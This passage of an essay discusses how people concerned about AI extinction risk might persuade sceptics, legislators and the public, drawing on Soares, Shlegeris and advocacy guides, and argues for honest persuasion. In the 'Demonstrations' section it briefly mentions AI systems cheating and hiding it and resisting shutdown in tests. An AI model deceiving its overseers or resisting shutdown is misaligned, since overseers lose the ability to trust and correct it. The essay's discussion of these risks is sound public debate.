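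Soares concedes that entrenched people sometimes make small shifts, which may add up. He says occasional clashes also help the speaker by exposing weak arguments. One reader, however, argued that an outside engineer has little reason to engage with a field that has long disagreed about basic matters and makes few predictions that distinguish its theories. If safety researchers stop trying to settle their disputes, they leave dismissers with that excuse. Good research could remove it, but only if some of the work tests claims on which the two sides disagree.

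### Demonstrations

Many sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wanted demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. A demonstration takes far longer to prepare than a conversation, but it can reach thousands of people, and an independent team can repeat it. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, says that examples of AI systems cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown, persuade people in Washington at least as much as advances in capability do.

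A demonstration can easily persuade someone of the wrong thing. Giving a doubtful programmer a good coding agent for an afternoon may convince him that AI is powerful, but it isn't evidence about whether people will keep control of it. If he thinks, as LeCun does, that engineers fix faults as they appear, a laboratory test in which an AI resists shutdown will look to him like one more fault to fix. The best demonstration for him would show competent engineers trying to fix the problem and failing. Safety researchers can't guarantee that result, and they should also tell him if the engineers succeed.

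### Onlookers, lawmakers and the public

Soares thinks an argument written for one person with a very different worldview won't convince that person but might convince bystanders. Addressing an audience can be a much better use of time. If a talk takes 30 hours to prepare and deliver and 200 people hear it, only 0.3% of them need to act for it to match the ten conversations in the worked case.

Onlookers can also learn what a dispute is about without waiting for the two sides to agree. Koçak and colleagues argue that their analysis of podcasts shows a bystander much of what the adversarial collaboration showed about the debate, without taking months of the experts' time. A listener who knows that the two sides disagree mainly about causes and forecasts can ignore a speaker who accuses the other side of not caring whether people die.

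Legislators can make rules for everyone, including companies whose staff remain unconvinced, and ControlAI's briefings suggest that many lawmakers are willing to listen. But technical people have to write and apply the tests a law requires, and legislators also take advice from researchers. According to Soares, many people in Washington believe that LeCun's view is the scientific consensus and that only a few radicals disagree. If so, ignoring dismissers altogether would leave them free to advise the people campaigners are trying to reach.

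Public concern may be the hardest to turn into action. One commenter on Soares's essay, who has followed the subject since 2023, said that people take an interest in AI risk and then lose heart because they can't influence it. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, replied that he had started a local chapter and made some impression on his federal representative's office, even though he considers himself a bad organiser. The first commenter answered that constant warnings and pickets tire people out. A politician impatiently asked ControlAI what he could do, which points to the same problem. Speakers can avoid some of it by being ready to say what listeners can do.

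### How blunt to be

Soares argues that people who fear extinction should say so plainly, and that many of them, especially in Washington, are too timid. Listeners pick up social cues, he says, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the idea teaches them that it is shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

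Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the real problem, which he says is compatible with being polite and telling a senator that he needn't agree. He thinks someone who lies awake worrying about superintelligence but talks about terrorists with bioweapons instead is wasting the meeting, may confuse the listener and may also seem evasive. He also objects when people who think the danger is substantial argue that it deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small.

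He applies this to SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that it had already been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson from the reaction of politicians such as J.D. Vance, who said that AI regulation would entrench existing companies. He thought they had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, partly because it included annual reports, which people who expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for. He admits that he and his friend each found support for what they already believed, so the veto doesn't show which of them was right.

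His newer evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is impressive for a book that predicts human extinction in its title, but praising a book as important is easier than accepting its conclusion. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The endorsements are therefore very weak evidence of how dismissive researchers respond to bluntness.

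Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, agreed in the comments that nobody should sound ashamed of their views. But he thinks it is a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't see it that way. The listener will wonder whether the speaker takes him for an idiot, and won't feel free to ask why anyone believes the claim. Shlegeris tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept. For example, he considers it easier to accept that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take people's possessions. He also doubted Soares's account of past events, saying that attitudes in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved, and that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack. Soares answered that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023. He also recalled telling the bill's drafters that a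 blunter version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he said this might be hindsight.

Some people can't honestly say what Soares wants them to say. One commenter, who puts the risk closer to 25%, thought a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures worse, and compared it to Iranian leftists who argued for ending the Shah's regime but didn't control what came next. Another rejected the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but still agreed with the advice. That commenter suggested finding the position one holds with confidence, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it, and stating it without embarrassment.

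Guides that favour a softer approach mostly advise on where to begin. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting with shared values, since everyone wants new technology to work as intended. It also recommends listening before explaining, telling the story of how one became concerned, admitting uncertainty and leaving the listener with some hope. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* suggests connecting AI to something the person already cares about, such as climate change. *Effective persuasion for AI alignment risk* cites the sales maxim "don't sell past the close" and recommends leaving out science-fictional details such as nanotechnology, because a listener can see that AI alignment is a serious problem without them.

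These two camps disagree less with each other than with people who never bring up extinction. The Center for AI Safety tells people to say "human extinction" instead of "existential risk". In its two-sentence summary of the problem, it says there is a good chance people won't be able to control AIs far smarter than themselves, and Soares would have little reason to object to that. Hobbhahn advises against opening with extinction, but many of his conversations reached it after half an hour.

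A former PauseAI staff member, commenting on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, described trying to recruit people through other concerns, hoping they would come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organisers of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with about 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also drew little attention. The staff member now thinks that extinction should come first in everything, with current events used as occasions to raise it. This is one person's account, and the artists may have had no interest in a pause, but it counts against the assumption that a milder message is bound to recruit more people.

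The chatbot experiments provide a little indirect support for candour, since telling conspiracy believers that the model would try to change their minds didn't clearly reduce its effect. With AI researchers, a reasonable compromise is to begin with a technical problem they can check, say early on that one's concern is extinction, and then show how the problem might lead to it. This gives up some of the goodwill that Hobbhahn gained by waiting, but the listener won't feel tricked later.

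Another commenter on Soares's essay wanted to go much further and treat people who work at AI companies as evil until they resign, arguing that a decade of friendly dialogue had failed. This might work through the third of the outcomes described at the start, by making a job uncomfortable for someone whose beliefs stay the same. A reader called TsviBT replied that someone can do an evil thing without being evil, and that calling people evil leaves them no room to change their minds gradually. It would also end the private conversations in which a researcher can concede a point with little at stake. Campaigners who want both to pressure researchers and to persuade them will probably need different people for each.

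### Persuading developers that powerful AI is near

So far V has been positive whenever the speaker is right about the risk, but it could also be negative. People who argue for existential risk claim both that very powerful AI is possible soon and that it would be dangerous, and an ambitious listener may accept only the first claim and try to build it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI and had been critical in the decision to start the company. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but his account is plausible.

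A few listeners who go on to make AI more capable could cancel out the benefit of many successful conversations. Suppose that out of every hundred listeners, six do something useful, worth one unit of benefit each, and two start working on making AI more capable. If each of those two does three units of harm, the hundred conversations have no net benefit.

Putting the danger first reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people can accept both claims and still try to build superintelligence. In one of Soares's examples of an honest statement, an imaginary developer says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that he is trying to build it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. If he is right, his joining the race might even help, but each of his competitors can believe the same about himself, and they can't all be right.

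The objection has weakened with time. When few people thought human-level AI was possible, arguing that it was could draw talent and money into building it. Anyone who follows the news now knows that large companies are trying to build it, so a worried academic reveals little by saying it's possible. People at those companies who dismiss the risk are already building as fast as they can, and an argument about danger can hardly make them go faster. The people most likely to be misdirected are gifted students and investors who haven't yet chosen what to do. This complicates the advice to concentrate on newcomers, because the people who are easiest to persuade also have the most freedom to do harm.

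The right argument also depends on what the listener already believes. Someone who expects superhuman AI soon but thinks it will be safe, perhaps because of Andrew Ng's or LeCun's optimism, only needs to hear why it could be dangerous. Someone who thinks it will never arrive also needs to hear why it could, but a speaker with time for only one argument should probably choose the danger. Asking "if it did arrive, what would keep it under control?" lets the listener consider the danger without first becoming excited about the technology.

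### Persuasion that works whether or not it is true

Scott Alexander's 2017 essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* divides methods of persuasion into symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon, such as violence or clever rhetoric, works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. An asymmetric weapon works better for people who are right, and Alexander's main example is honest debate. Someone who relies on symmetric weapons can win only through luck or greater resources, and has no protection if he is wrong.

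Suppose a technique persuades 30 of every 100 listeners whether or not the speaker is right. If convincing someone of a truth does one unit of good and convincing someone of a falsehood does one unit of harm, the technique does good on average only if the speaker is more than 50% likely to be right. Now suppose another technique relies on evidence that listeners can check, and persuades 30 of every 100 when the speaker is right but 10 when he is wrong. It does good on average if he is more than 25% likely to be right, since at 25% the good and harm are equal (0.25 × 30 = 0.75 × 10). People who are unsure whether they are right, as nearly everyone in this dispute should be, therefore have the most to gain from the second kind of technique.

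Argument favors the side that is right only if listeners can tell good evidence from bad, and the election experiments with chatbots suggest that they often can't. Alexander claims only that debate works when two people talk directly to each other, both want to be there, neither is trying to impress an audience, and they stay on one subject. He says people who call facts useless have seldom tried this, and he accepts that it is slow. Gates's interviews came fairly close to meeting these conditions, unlike a debate on a stage.

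*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a study by Gates and Collin Burns, set off an argument about the limits of acceptable persuasion. One commenter suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas that fit a researcher's existing views and letting their implications sink in over several months. Another was alarmed and replied that people should select arguments for truth, not for how convincing they are. The first answered that everything said would be true, and that he would be happy for the other side to use the same method on him. He also argued that steering people's attention to a topic leaves them free to reject the conclusion, whereas pushing them to it in one leap does not.

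His test is a good one and rules out a fair amount. Few people would be content for an AI company's publicity department to lead them step by step to the view that AI is harmless while hiding that goal, even if every step were true. Most would accept it if the company stated its view at the outset and named the best objections. By the same standard, a campaigner who shows a researcher Jacob Steinhardt's technical posts should be willing to say why.

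There is also a practical argument for honesty. *How to talk to people about AI threat* points out that the other side has far more money to spend on flawed but persuasive arguments, so the worried side would lose a contest of manipulation. This should appeal even to campaigners who are certain they are right. But it assumes that the worried side is right, and it would stop applying if that side became the richer one, whereas Alexander's reason would still hold.

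Arguing honestly matters even with eight billion lives at stake, because someone who is confident but wrong can justify deception in the same way as someone who is right. A campaigner might argue that if the risk is real, a misleading advertisement that reduced it could save more people than any honest conversation. Someone who believes that AI will cure most diseases, and that millions will die if it is delayed, could likewise justify misleading the public about its dangers. If both sides did this, each would be harder to correct, and listeners who discovered the deception would have good reason to disbelieve the next warning, even a true one.
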